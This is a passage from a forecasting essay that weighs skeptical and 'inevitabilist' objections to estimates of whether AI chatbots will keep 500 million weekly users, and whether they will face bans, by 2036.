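A skeptic would say that the 90 percent forecast leaves out the finances. Companies give chatbots away to about 1.1 billion people, and if free access ended, only the 100 million who pay would be certain to remain. That is far below the threshold. Use of railways and the internet kept growing through their crashes, but a chatbot costs its maker money every time someone uses it.

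Even if a crash before 2036 were certain, the forecast would fall to 50 percent only if there were an even chance that weekly users then dropped below 500 million and were still below it at the end of 2036. That chance seems too high. A company short of money could serve free users with a smaller model or show them ads, and a rival could offer an open-weight model without having paid to train it. If the chance after a crash were 25 percent, the forecast would be 75 percent. The skeptic should not subtract those 25 points from the 90, though, because some of the hyped technologies in the 40 percent class failed for lack of funding.

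Legal limits could reduce use further. If a fifth of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are duplicates, a crash drives away 40 percent of the rest, and laws on children, schools and workplaces remove 15 percent of those who remain, about 490 million users would be left, just under the threshold. All three assumptions would have to hold, with no growth in between and nobody relying on a different chatbot.

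The skeptic has a better case on the question about bans. Italian voters turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and AI has had no comparable accident. If one is likely by 2035, the nuclear class deserves much more than a tenth of the weight, and a forecast of 30 percent would be reasonable. The AP-NORC poll suggests that such an accident would add to a good deal of existing unease, at least in the United States.

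### The inevitabilist

Someone who thinks AI is unstoppable would say 90 percent is too low, and would point first to competition between states. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. As long as governments think this way, a worldwide halt to training is unlikely, and the 1 percent allowed for it may be too high.

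Competition protects public chatbots less well. A government that fears falling behind needs capable models for its army, scientists and companies, but it could keep those and still ban the public from using chatbots. Competition may not sway voters either. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans rated competing with China as highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

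Open weights make a ban harder to enforce, but the question is whether a ban is in force, so a widely evaded ban would still count. Open weights might even make a ban more likely, if criminals used models with the safeguards removed. Their effect on use is clearer. Few people would bother to run a model themselves, but new companies could use open weights to offer cheap chatbots after the old companies had failed.

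To raise the forecast on the question about use from 90 to 99 percent, the inevitabilist has to put almost all the weight on everyday technologies and assume that more than 99 percent of them survive ten years. The ten technologies of 1955 produce a rate that high only because replacement counts as survival and because the list was short and compiled with hindsight.
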